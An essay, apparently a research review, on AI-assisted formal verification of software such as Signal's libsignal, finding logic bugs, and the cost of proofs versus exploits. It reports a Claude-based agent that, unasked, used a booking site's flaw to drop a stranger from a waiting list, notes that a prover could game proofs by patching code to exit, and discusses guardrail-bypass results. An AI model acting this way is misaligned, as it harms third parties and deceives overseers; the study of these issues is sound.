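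The agents had a published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to follow. Open problems have no such proof, and when DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus attempted some, it proved 9 of 353 from a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. Proving a program safe falls somewhere between following a published proof and solving an open problem. Nobody has published a proof that a given program is safe, but its programmers usually had some reason to think it would work, and most steps of the proof are routine.

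The claim about the program may also be false, in which case it cannot be proved. Even a true claim may become false with the next release, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem has to be proved only once.

The largest difference is in what people have to read. The theorem takes one line to state, using only whole numbers, addition and powers. A security claim needs a description of the attacker, the program and the machine, and any of these can be inaccurate. For example, *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents' memory from tampering, proves kernel-checked theorems about a model of the system, and a supplement lists ten ways the model departs from the original design.

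Progress on programs has nevertheless been quick. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a benchmark called CLEVER, which asked models to write a specification, a program and a Lean proof connecting the two. Every method tested did poorly. The most impressive results in 2026 came from tasks that took little work to specify. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes how AI translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook on program logic from Rocq to Lean and proved the translations faithful. This took people about two days, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand, and one definition of a faithful translation covered the whole task. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel took six weeks to move CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, into Lean.

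### AlphaProof Code and Signal

The most ambitious proof about existing software so far concerns libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol that the messaging apps Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages use. Google DeepMind announced the proof on 10 November 2026. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes proofs that reach down to machine instructions.

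Two parts of the protocol matter here. A handshake called PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret even if one of them is offline, using information that person has left on a server. The Triple Ratchet then derives a new key for every message and regularly mixes in fresh secrets. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved four properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** nobody else learns the secret the two people agreed on.
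- **Authentication:** a message comes from the person it appears to come from.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** once a thief loses access to the device, later messages become secret again.

Most earlier proofs about cryptographic protocols stopped at the design. But in Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, the company's own account of verifying its cryptographic library, the code that ships rarely looks like the clean algorithm in a standard, because programmers add low-level tricks for speed and for particular processors. DeepMind therefore worked on the compiled program, which also meant that nobody had to trust the compiler. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption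 protocol* describe the steps:

1. Researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification.
2. Agents wrote Lean definitions of AArch64, the instruction set of most modern phones. These definitions state what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory, and how Linux processes and system calls behave.
3. Agents running on DeepMind's Gemini Carbon model wrote the proofs. About 1.2 million lines concern the protocol, and about 5.3 million connect it to the instructions in the compiled program.
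4. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel confirmed that it established the approved specification.
5. Agents audited the result and marked about 1 percent of the code for people to examine.

The work took four weeks. Four-fifths of the proof deals with the gap between the protocol and the machine code, which has no counterpart in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

In a comment on Schneier's post *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), Clive Robinson asks who will read six million lines when a paperback has about 10,000. By his measure the proof fills 650 paperbacks, but nobody needs to read it because the kernel has checked it. People do have to read the specifications and the model of the machine, which total about 26,000 lines, or fewer than three paperbacks. The 1 percent that the agents marked would add six or seven more if it refers to the whole proof.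 The kernel doesn't check the agents' choice of that 1 percent, so the choice deserves less trust than the proof.

### What the Signal proof assumed or left out

DeepMind examined a small command-line program linked to libsignal and built for Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The proofs treat the parts of the system differently:

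| Part | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Setting up one-to-one conversations and exchanging messages | Proved for the compiled program |
| Basic cryptographic functions | Assumed to behave as their contracts state |
| Processor and operating system | Described by a model that people must trust |
| Key generation | Left out |
| Signal's phone apps and everything else on the phone | Left out |

Libnanews' *Signal* is the source for the second row. A contract states what a function should return, and the proof relies on it without examining the function's code. Other researchers have proved some functions of this kind. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, a system that verified curve25519-dalek, an arithmetic library that Signal uses, within hours of receiving the contracts. The verification covers only the portable version of the library, not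 the versions that use special processor instructions for speed, and it uses a different proof tool. The two results therefore support each other but do not form a single proof.

The paper also uses two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encrypted data can be read only with the right key, and considers everything an attacker could do by intercepting, replaying and recombining messages. A computational proof is more realistic, and shows that an attacker with limited computing power could break the protocol only by breaking one of the underlying cryptographic functions. EconoTimes reports that the computational proofs address only attackers with ordinary computers. The handshake's protection against a future quantum computer rests on a symbolic proof, so it has weaker support than the rest.

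Robinson's other complaint is about the phone itself. Someone who controls the phone can read messages on the screen before the app encrypts them, and no theorem about libsignal prevents that. Post-compromise security doesn't help either while the intruder still has access.

### Two old bugs as a control

DeepMind needed to show that a program could fail to meet its specifications. If the assumptions had contradicted each other, for example, even an insecure program would have satisfied the theorem. The researchers put two real bugs, which Signal had fixed long before, back into isolated copies of the code. For each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program violated a symbolic security theorem.

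This is stronger evidence than a failed proof attempt, which might only have meant that the agents gave up. A sound kernel can't accept both a theorem and its negation, so the specification excludes at least these two bugs. The result doesn't show how many other flaws it would exclude. The team chose bugs that were already public, and a few flaws that someone else had chosen and the agents had not seen would have been a stronger test.

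The same kernel thus checked proofs that the current code is secure in the specified sense and that the old versions were not. Attackers can use the second kind of proof, because refuting a security theorem means finding an attack, at least in the model, and the specifications are now public. But a proof that a program is secure is of little use to attackers, except to show them where not to look. Better provers help both sides find flaws, but they also let defenders stop looking once they have proved the code secure in the specified sense.

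### How far the Signal result carries

Signal was an unusually favourable target because its developers publish precise specifications of the protocol and researchers have analysed it by machine for a decade. Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* (2026) follows a 2016 analysis of a similar model by the same researcher, using another tool. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of Signal's new post-quantum code, which run automatically and raise an error when a code change breaks them. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, relaying a Wired report, notes that this earlier verification gave DeepMind a head start. A separate project, Signal Shot, aims to verify the same protocol, and Tegmark's slides set out its stages.

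DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined, which helps explain how it finished in four weeks. A proof can succeed only if the code is correct. On a program like Firefox, with hundreds of flaws in a single release, the agents would keep finding bugs that somebody would have to fix before the proofs could succeed.

UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind did the work without charge and has not disclosed what it cost. The Fermat proof provides a basis for a rough estimate. Claude used about six billion output tokens to write its 13 million lines, or about 460 per line. At that rate, 6.5 million lines would take three billion tokens. Mythos Preview cost the UK AI Security Institute about $125 per million tokens, which would make the total around $375,000, excluding the researchers' time. The true figure could easily be several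 times higher or lower.

A partial proof can also lead people to trust code it doesn't cover. In February 2026, Symbolic Software, the firm behind Verifpal, published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, which had done the earlier work for Signal. The firm's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) gives its side of the dispute that followed, in which Cryspen accused it of acting in bad faith. Regardless of who was at fault, users of a library described as verified need to know which parts the proofs cover.

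For new software, a developer can have an AI system write the program and its proof together, choosing code that is easy to prove. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that built a large collection of security software this way in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proofs. The proofs excluded whole classes of defects, while standard test data, trials with other software and human review caught defects that the proofs missed. One of these, in an encoder for a post-quantum encryption scheme, came from a specification that didn't match the published standard.

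Chaudhuri, the Signal paper's first author, told Wired that there is "a long distance to go" before the method reaches all the world's software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*. He also wants to avoid having AI write both the goals and the proofs, which he compares to taking an exam you wrote yourself. Human experts reviewed the goals for Signal, and the value of the 6.5 million lines of proof depends on how carefully they did so.

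## Whether harm can be recognised without a full specification

Human experts had to decide what the Signal proofs should rule out before any agent could write them. An attacker can skip that step. Another flaw in the buffer function from the first section shows why this matters.

### A leak inside the buffer

Suppose the server reuses one 4,096-byte buffer for every client and never clears it. Alice stores 3,000 bytes, including her home address, and disconnects. Bob then stores 100 bytes, which replace only the first 100 of hers, and asks for 2,900 bytes starting at offset 100. Both conditions of the repaired check hold, so the function sends him the rest of Alice's data.

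The Lean theorem is still true, because the copy never leaves the buffer. AddressSanitizer reports no error, because the program is allowed to read every byte there. A sanitizer that detects reads of uninitialised memory would miss the leak too, because Alice's request wrote those bytes.

Bob recognises an address and knows he has found something valuable, although he never wrote down a rule that the server broke. The server's owner can prove the leak impossible only after stating what must not happen. One way is to keep a variable, `filled`, for the number of bytes the current client has stored, and to check requests against it:

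```
if (length <= filled && offset <= filled - length)
    copy(reply, buffer + offset, length);
```

The old proof works with `filled` in place of 4,096, so the new claim needs almost no new reasoning. The hard part was noticing that the buffer's size was the wrong limit.

The attacker's lead is smaller than it looks. Bob can recognise an address, but he might mistake a leaked encryption key for random noise, and a program that probes thousands of servers can't rely on a person to recognise leaked data. It can instead open two accounts, store a distinctive marker with one and check whether the other can read it. The server's owner can run the same test.

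The owner also doesn't have to foresee this particular leak, because a specification can describe the right answer instead of listing the forbidden ones. In this case, it would require that byte `i` of the reply equal byte `offset + i` of whatever the current client stored, and that the server refuse any request that runs past the end. This excludes Alice's data without mentioning other clients. Such a functional specification works only where someone can define the right answer for every input. Like the seL4 proof that Spectre bypassed, it also wouldn't stop a leak through timing.

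### Which harms come with a definition

Sanitizers work on any C program because memory safety means the same thing in all of them. Lecture slides from the New Jersey Institute of Technology call such a test an implicit oracle and note that it is limited to facts that are true of all programs, and that most bugs in most programs don't cause crashes.

| Kind of harm | Example | How someone recognises one case | What a proof needs |
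|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule that holds for all programs | The copy leaves the buffer | A sanitizer stops the program | One definition, reusable everywhere |
| Breaks a rule of this program | Bob receives Alice's data | Someone who knows whose data it is looks at the reply | A statement of this program's rules |
| Breaks no rule that anyone has made precise | A chatbot gives dangerous advice | People judge the case and may disagree | A definition that nobody has yet written |

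How often each kind matters depends on the target. Böhme says memory-safety errors make up 80 percent of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit in the wild, citing a Google Project Zero record that consists mostly of flaws in browsers, phones and operating systems. The proportions differ for business applications on the web. Help Net Security's *The attacks that worked in 2026 didn't break anything* (2026), written by someone at the security company Sweet Security, describes authorised attacks on the live systems of 41 American companies. Of the 230 ways in that the attackers proved, 43 percent were failures of access control, meaning the rules about who may do what, and 7 percent were injection, which smuggles commands into a program's input.

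The most common single path, with 39 cases, closely resembled Bob's request. A customer logs in to a billing site, opens an invoice, changes the invoice number in the request and receives another customer's invoice, because nobody wrote a check on who owns it. The second most common, with 38 cases, was bypassing the login, for example by reaching a service through an address that the gateway in front of it didn't inspect. The service relied on the gateway to check logins. Sweet Security sells protection against such attacks and chose which ones to try, so the percentages may not match what criminals do. But the requests were well formed, and the logs recorded the invoice request as an ordinary success.

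An agent can exploit such a flaw without meaning to attack anything. In August 2026, someone asked an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to book a gym class in Australia. The agent noticed that the site let any user cancel anyone else's booking and, although nobody had asked it to, took whoever was first in line off the waiting list.

### Finding an oracle for a logic bug

Logic bugs break a program's intended rules without causing a crash or memory error. A bug-hunter looking for them has the same difficulty as the defender, because a fuzzer can send a billion requests to a billing site and get only normal-looking replies. In the conference talk *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, Drescher (2026) attributes the growing attention to logic bugs to memory-safe languages such as Rust. His case study is site isolation, the browser's rule that keeps one website's data away from another's. A tester can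 check that rule only with a way to tell which site each piece of data belongs to.

One way to get an oracle is to compare the program with another that does the same job. An old version of Rust's library for regular expressions (text-search patterns) had a bug with the pattern `.abb|b`, which matches any character followed by "abb", or else a single "b". Given the text "zabb", the library returned just "b" when it should have returned the whole text. A fuzzer that only detects crashes would miss this bug. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) wrote a small fuzzer to catch it. The fuzzer found a different bug first, then the intended one. He recommends writing a slow, simple version of an algorithm and comparing its answers with those of the fast one. He admits that his experiment is weak evidence because he knew in advance which bug he was looking for.

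Few programs have a simple twin, but a large program often contains many pieces of similar code that can be compared. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues treated code as evidence of what its programmers believed. Following a pointer implies a belief that it is valid, so a later test for an invalid pointer contradicts that belief. If 99 functions lock a piece of data before changing it and one doesn't, the exception is probably a bug. This comparison fails when the same mistake is everywhere, as when no function in Alice's server clears its buffer.

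*Non-Distinguishable Inconsistencies as a Deterministic Oracle* looks for two paths through a function that leave memory in different states, such as released on one path and still in use on the other, while giving the caller no way to tell which path ran. No caller can handle both correctly, so something is wrong whatever rule the programmers had in mind. The method can detect this without counting votes.

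Language models can also guess rules from words. Anthropic describes an agent that reads a function's name, comments and type annotations, infers properties the function should have, and writes tests that try many inputs against each property. The name `sort`, for instance, implies that the output should be in order and contain the same items as the input. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 looked at past fixes to find similar bugs that nobody had addressed. A past fix is useful because it records a rule that the developers cared enough about to enforce.

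Where no mechanical test exists, people or more models have to judge the reports. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) summarises a study of networking software by the security company Forescout, in which automated analysis produced 312 distinct candidates in about 10 hours, and confirming 99 of them took about 80 hours. GitHub's code reviewer uses agreement between models instead. Its cheapest tier publishes a comment when enough of its four reviewers report the same problem, so it can miss a real bug that only one of them noticed. In the most accurate tier, where another model checks the reviewers' findings, 75 percent of comments pointed to real issues. That is good for a reviewer, but a sanitizer raises almost no false alarms.

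### Anthropic's study of logic bugs

On 2 December 2026, Marius Fleischer, Alex Matrosov, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr published Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*. They define logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with a program's invariants, the implicit rules for how it should work. They compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, testing them on historical bugs and searching for unknown ones, and the simplest methods worked best.

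TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic*, an Italian news report, describes agentic code review as the most effective approach. In this approach, the model actively examines the software instead of reading one passage and giving an opinion. The models found logic bugs without human guidance or outside tools.

A test on old bugs is easier to score than a search for unknown ones, because the developers' fix shows which rule the program broke and a tester can compare the model's report with it. But the model may have read about an old bug during training, and a list of old bugs can't be used to judge a report that isn't on it. In a search for unknown bugs, someone has to decide whether each report describes a mistake or a deliberate choice. TecnoAndroid makes the same point and adds that people still need to judge how much a defect matters.

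One plausible conjecture is that simple methods succeed because an agent reading the code can drop its first idea of the rule when a comment or another function contradicts it. If one step instead writes down a rule and a later step tests the program against it, any mistake in the rule spoils everything that follows. It's also possible that the models have become good enough that extra machinery hinders them.

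The result counts against the strongest reading of Wei's law, which would suggest that models have little skill at a task with no easy check. The models may have picked up the skill from general training on code. Evidence from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, also suggests that reading code is a different way of searching, not just a slower kind of fuzzing. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared the fuzzer Fuzzilli with BigSleep, Google's bug-finding system based on language models. Over six months BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25 percent. That comparison tends to underestimate overlap, so Project Zero also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, which gave an overlap of roughly 60 percent. On either figure, each method finds many flaws that the other misses.

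Attackers can use the same models, but they also get a list of claims they can't confirm automatically. An attacker who can test a claim on the real target can find out whether it is true, but risks being noticed. A maintainer can replay Bob's request on a test server without risk, but someone still has to agree that Bob should not have received the reply.

### Whether a flaw matters

Confirming a flaw does not show how much harm it could do. Help Net Security gives the full set of ratings, before and after outside review, for the 27 catalogued flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. Echo, which sells security for software supply chains, compiled the figures.

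| Severity | Model's rating | Later rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The two ratings differed for 14 flaws. The model's was too high for 13 of them and too low for one, a flaw in the data-processing tool jq. The model was much better at judging whether flaws existed at all. Outside security firms confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 candidates they examined, or 90.8 percent. Those 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so this figure may overstate the model's accuracy, but it is far higher than the rate of about one in two for the ratings.

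The later ratings can be disputed too. The model called a flaw in the storage system MinIO critical, an outside firm called it high, and MinIO settled on medium. To exploit it, an attacker would already need the system's root credential and could then only read data. Source code rarely shows who holds such credentials or how people install the software. A maintainer also has to rate a flaw for everyone who runs the program, while an attacker only needs to know whether it works on one target. Of 45 reports about curl, 36 described harmless bugs, which fits this pattern.

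### Proofs that left something out

Böhme argues that no defence can be final. His reasons concern the choice of security properties, the models used to reason about a program, and the people and tools that everyone has to trust. In each case, he thinks, an attacker can do what a guarantee was supposed to prevent without violating the guarantee as stated.

This can also happen with no proof involved. Google released Markup, a tool for cropping images, with Android 9 in 2018. As with the uncleared buffer, the tool did what its developers had thought to require. But it only marked part of an image as cropped and left the data in the file, so a person who cropped the number out of a photograph of a credit card could still reveal it by sharing the file. Researchers noticed the flaw in 2023.

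Böhme's cases with proofs follow the same pattern:

| System | What people proved | What attackers or critics used |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, an operating-system core | Secret data doesn't influence outputs | Differences in timing (Spectre) |
| Two designs for enclaves, protected areas for running sensitive code | The enclave is secure | Nine assumptions about the software and hardware around it |
| CompCert, a compiler | The compiled program behaves like the source | An axiom that was false in practice |
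| Nakamoto's consensus protocol, which Bitcoin uses | Safety and liveness | Participants who vote more than once, and split networks |

The enclave designers had assumed, for example, that all components used the same key size and that only one instruction could resume an interrupted enclave. The researchers who examined the designs showed how to attack them through each of the nine assumptions.

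A correct compiler can also undo a repair. Suppose the server gives each client a new buffer and clears it before freeing the memory. The program never reads the zeros, so the compiler may delete the clearing, leaving Alice's data in memory where a later leak could expose it. Böhme cites research by D'Silva and colleagues on such optimisations. They have been proved to preserve a program's meaning, but the definition of "meaning" in the proofs leaves out what remains in memory.

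These cases support Böhme's claim that a proof gives no guarantee beyond its assumptions. They give weaker support to the claim that attackers will always find a way, since he picked examples where someone did. They also don't show how much harder the proof made the attack. After the buffer proof, Bob can still read Alice's data, but he can no longer read the rest of the server's memory.

Böhme doesn't reject proofs. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted that program verification was "bound to fail", because mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing it and nobody would discuss long proofs about programs. Böhme thinks a systematic search for counterexamples could replace that discussion. In what he calls vulnerability-guided hardening, defenders look for an attack that succeeds despite the guarantee, fix both the program and the method that missed the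 attack, and repeat. After Spectre, for instance, researchers knew that a secure seL4 also needs running times that don't depend on secrets. Turning that into precise rules is still hard, because processors have many optimisations that can affect timing and manufacturers keep adding more.

### Checking the specification

Since the proof assistant's kernel checks the proof, most of the remaining work is to find out whether the theorem means what its readers think, which can take time. According to Böhme, Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week to understand seL4's correctness proof well enough to prepare two lectures on it. Böhme also cites a study of people translating English requirements into a formal logic about time, which found errors throughout.

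Machines can catch some bad specifications. One common mistake is an assumption that can never hold, as here:

```
theorem stays_inside (offset length i : Nat)
    (h : length < 0) :
    offset + i < 4096 := by omega
```

No natural number is below zero, so the theorem covers no requests, and Lean accepts it. The author can check for this by trying to give one example that satisfies the assumptions. For the original theorem, offset 0, length 1 and `i` = 0 satisfy them. The example is a witness for an existential claim, so checking it takes little computation.

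Another method is to test the specification on programs that should fail it, as DeepMind did with Signal's two old bugs. A server that doesn't clear its buffer satisfies the memory-safety theorem, so testing one would show that the theorem doesn't protect Alice. But somebody first has to think of such a server. A specification should also accept programs that ought to pass, which can be checked with standard test data, as with the post-quantum encoder written in SPARK.

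Old systems often have no reliable specification to check against. @IT's *「仕様書がない」のにテストをどう作る？*, a Japanese article on replacing such systems, recommends running the same past transactions through the old and new programs and comparing the results. This comparison treats the old program's mistakes as correct, and so do tests that an AI system writes from the existing code. The article reports that the same AI system will find such a mistake if someone asks it for inputs that might overflow a field. It advises keeping tests of existing behaviour separate from the search for bugs, and recording whether each expected result came from the old program, the business or the AI.

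Test data can also hide faults. To protect customers' privacy, one team replaced every name with the same short test name. Long names had been overflowing a column on printed forms, and the replacement made that fault disappear from the tests.

### Guardrails on AI models

AI models have no functional specification like the one that determined the buffer's reply. Their developers want them to help with chemistry homework but refuse to help make a poison, and both requests can use the same words. Developers therefore add guardrails, which are rules or filters meant to detect and block harmful requests.

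Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, there is a prompt that makes the AI ignore them. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, the proof builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

The theorem must assume more than that the set of guardrails is finite, because a single rule to refuse every prompt is a finite set that no prompt can bypass. Gödel's theorem also needs more than a finite list of axioms, since it applies only to consistent theories that can express basic arithmetic, and some weaker theories are complete. For guardrails, the theorem presumably also assumes that the model keeps answering a wide range of questions in ordinary language. Vassilev stresses that language is rich enough to hide harmful intent in endless ways.

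The theorem doesn't help attackers find the prompt. Like the results about unprovable programs, it proves that something exists but not how rare it is. Vassilev uses the theorem to argue for constant searching for new attacks, constant updates and preparation for recovery, until finding an exploit costs more than attackers can spend. This is close to Breunig's view of hardening software.

Help Net Security also mentions attacks that bypassed model-level guardrails in 72 percent of cases for Claude Haiku and 57 percent for GPT-4o. The attacks relied on fine-tuning (further training of the model), so they show that guardrails are fragile but don't test a theorem about prompts.

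Attackers of AI models sometimes lack an oracle too. An attacker who tricks a model into revealing a password can try it, but one who gets instructions for making a weapon may have no safe way to check whether they are correct, and the model may have invented them.

Researchers judge attacks and defences by different standards. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, observes that "defensive claims are implicitly universal, whereas attack claims need only be existential". An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model in favourable conditions. For example, some attacks that reconstruct private training data from a model's training updates work best when each update comes from a single example. Readers expect a defence to work across many models and data sets, and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model less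 useful.

Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a further group of surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 2.10 to 1 at security conferences but only by 1.12 to 1 at AI conferences, and NeurIPS had more papers on defences. The logic of universal claims can't be the only cause of the imbalance, because it doesn't change from one conference to another. What reviewers reward seems to matter too. The counts also depend on which surveys Zhang chose, and the most lopsided surveys were about particular kinds of attack.

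### Evidence that would decide the point

The disagreement is partly about whether defenders can state the right property before an attacker finds the gap. Researchers could test this much as Anthropic tested bug-finding. They could take versions of programs from before someone discovered a serious logic bug, have people or AI systems write specifications from the documentation, and count how many the flawed program violates. The bugs would have to be newer than the AI systems' training data. The repaired program would also have to satisfy the same specifications, since otherwise a specification that forbids everything would get a perfect score.

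If most specifications caught the later bug, having to anticipate harms would be a small obstacle for the defender, and proofs could protect billing sites as well as memory buffers. If most missed it, proofs would mainly help against harms that are already defined, such as memory errors.

A second test would give attackers equal budgets to attack verified programs and unverified programs that do the same jobs. It would record how many attacks succeeded, how much of the budget each used, and whether each broke a proved property or bypassed it. Böhme's cases show that attackers can bypass a proof, but only a comparison like this would show how much more effort that takes than attacking an unverified program.

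## What proofs of real software cost compared with exploits

A defender who has stated the right property still has to pay for the proof, and for decades few could afford one. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI-written proofs ought to cover, reports that the operating-system kernel seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. The seL4 team reported in 2009 that some 8,700 lines of C had needed about 200,000 lines of proof. At $200,000 per person-year, the proof would have cost about $4 million, or $460 per line of C.

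The C compiler CompCert, whose development Xavier Leroy led at the French research institute INRIA, has roughly 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of code. Its proof and seL4's both establish far more than freedom from crashes. The seL4 proof, for instance, shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires. Even so, needing ten or twenty lines of proof for every line of code limited the method to small, critical programs.

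### Cheaper proofs with AI agents

AI agents have already greatly reduced the human labour that proofs require. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about a compiler that took about 96 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, when a comparable proof had taken months by hand. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, spent four person-weeks in 2025 proving that its rule for reserve balances always leaves accounts able to pay their fees. It guesses that the same proof would now take less than one person-week. The work exposed a bug in the rule's design before anyone had programmed it.

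The lowest price comes from Inc. Russia, a business news site. It reports that an AI tool verified part of the Signal messenger's cryptography in half a day for under $500, a job that had earlier taken three specialists five months. At the same assumed salary, the specialists' work would cost $250,000. The job may be CryptoProver's verification of Signal's arithmetic library, which it resembles. If so, the $500 doesn't cover writing the contracts, which CryptoProver received in advance.

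Someone also has to direct the work. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert at Galois, a verification company, reports that Claude Code completed many complex proof steps alone but needed him as its "project manager" for the proof as a whole. That account describes older models, and the largest study of 2026 removed much of this work by taking its specifications from existing tests.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

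Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Theorem, a company that specialises in verifying programs, published the study on 22 October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents it as an answer to AI systems that find and exploit bugs easily. The method, which Lim and colleagues call OSS-Verify, starts from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Each project in it maintains one or more fuzz tests, short functions that take a string of bytes and pass it to the project's code. The steps are:

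1. A compiler turns the library and one fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V, an open design for processors. For C and C++ code, it adds AddressSanitizer and a companion tool that catches operations the language leaves undefined, so that both kinds of error become crashes.
2. Software combines this program with Theorem's formal descriptions of RISC-V and of Linux processes, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
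3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq.
4. Rocq's kernel checks the proof.

The theorem covers every input smaller than 64 MB, a set whose size is a number with more than 150 million digits. For each input, the program must end normally, with no endless loop, memory error or failed assertion, under every memory layout and operating system response the model allows. Many fuzz tests also check other properties, such as that decompressing compressed data returns the original, and the theorem then covers those too.

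Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points (one for each fuzz test) in 123 libraries. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. The smaller total fits the typical length better, since 239 proofs of 600,000 lines come to about 143 million lines. The billion might include drafts that Claude threw away.

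### How a stuck proof exposed a bug

A fuzzer must build each input and run the program on it, so fuzzers mostly try small inputs. In a proof, the input's length is a variable `n` less than 64 MB, so covering an input of 60 million bytes takes no more work than covering one of six bytes. If some value of `n` makes a counter wrap around, the proof has a case that nobody can complete, as with the faulty buffer check.

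One bug that Claude found this way, in an image decoder, takes almost 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory to trigger. RBC-Ukraine's news report *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* lists others: a counter that could fall below zero and cause a write outside its buffer during decompression, a vulnerability in the widely used XML parser libexpat, and a logic error that let a program get around a limit on loading files. Lim and colleagues put the total in the hundreds.

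When Claude found a real bug, it wrote a patch, the software generated a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proved that instead. Claude could have made the proof easy by patching the program to exit immediately, since such a program never crashes. To discourage this, the researchers penalised patches and logged and audited each one. They also gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, so that a reviewer could know this without reading 600,000 lines.

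The theorem holds for the patched program, so the proof gives no assurance to people who run the library as released until the maintainers adopt the patch.

### What the theorems leave out

Anthropic notes that a proof covers only what it states, and that the method currently handles only single-threaded RISC-V programs that are statically linked, meaning all their code is in one file, and run in a model of Linux. That excludes browsers and most large servers, which run many threads. The 64 MB limit matters less, because anyone can raise it by regenerating the theorem and repeating the proof.

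The program in the theorem also differs from the one people run, which usually has no sanitizer and targets a different processor. Most memory errors come from the source code and would appear in both versions, but an error that a compiler introduces for one processor would appear in only one. The descriptions of RISC-V and Linux can also be wrong. Verifying xv6, a teaching operating system of 6,657 lines, took 102 days and exposed 11 bugs in it, plus one in an existing formal description of RISC-V.

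Lim and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A fuzz test usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order, so the proof covers only that order. Their example is a library that reads a stream of `cap` bytes in pieces and keeps its current position in `pos`. A request for `len` bytes must stop at the end of the stream:

```
faulty:    if (len > cap)        len = cap;
correct:   if (len > cap - pos)  len = cap - pos;
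```

Suppose the stream has 64 bytes and a program requests 40 bytes twice. The first request moves `pos` to 40. On the second, the faulty check passes because 40 is less than 64, so the library reads bytes 40 to 79, 16 of them past the end. The fuzz test in the example opens the stream, reads once and closes it. At that single read `pos` is 0, where the two lines do the same thing, so a proof that the test never crashes is correct even though the library is still vulnerable.

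They propose to replace fuzz tests with what they call verification harnesses. Such a harness turns its input bytes into an arbitrary sequence of library calls, skipping any that break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. A proof about the harness covers every program that uses the library properly. They have published harnesses for 29 libraries. Proofs about these harnesses are harder, because the prover needs an invariant that holds after any number of calls (here, that `pos` never exceeds `cap`).

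Some fuzz tests already do part of this. RBC-Ukraine's list includes a read outside permitted memory that depends on the order of operations on file handles, so at least one of the 239 tests must have either varied the order or used a fixed order that happened to trigger the bug. A person could read the tests, which are short, to find out how many of the others use only one order of calls.

Inc. Russia quotes Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, as saying that his firm spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more flaws in the verified code with its own tests. His company sells testing, but his account is consistent with the Lean version of zlib, where both bugs were outside what the theorem covered. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications may give developers a false sense of security.

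### Prices on both sides

Exploit prices are easier to find, though most come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview built a working exploit for the Linux kernel for under $2,000. The UK AI Security Institute's test on a simulated corporate network works out to about $42,000 per complete break-in.

RBC-Ukraine reports the length of the proofs for the 123 libraries but not their cost, and DeepMind has not disclosed the cost of its Signal proof either. Lim and colleagues say the method still needs lower token costs, among other things. At the rates used in the earlier estimate for Signal, a proof of 600,000 lines would cost about $35,000, and all 180 million lines would cost about $10 million.

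| Claim | Price | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 meets its specification | $4 million | 20 person-years at an assumed salary |
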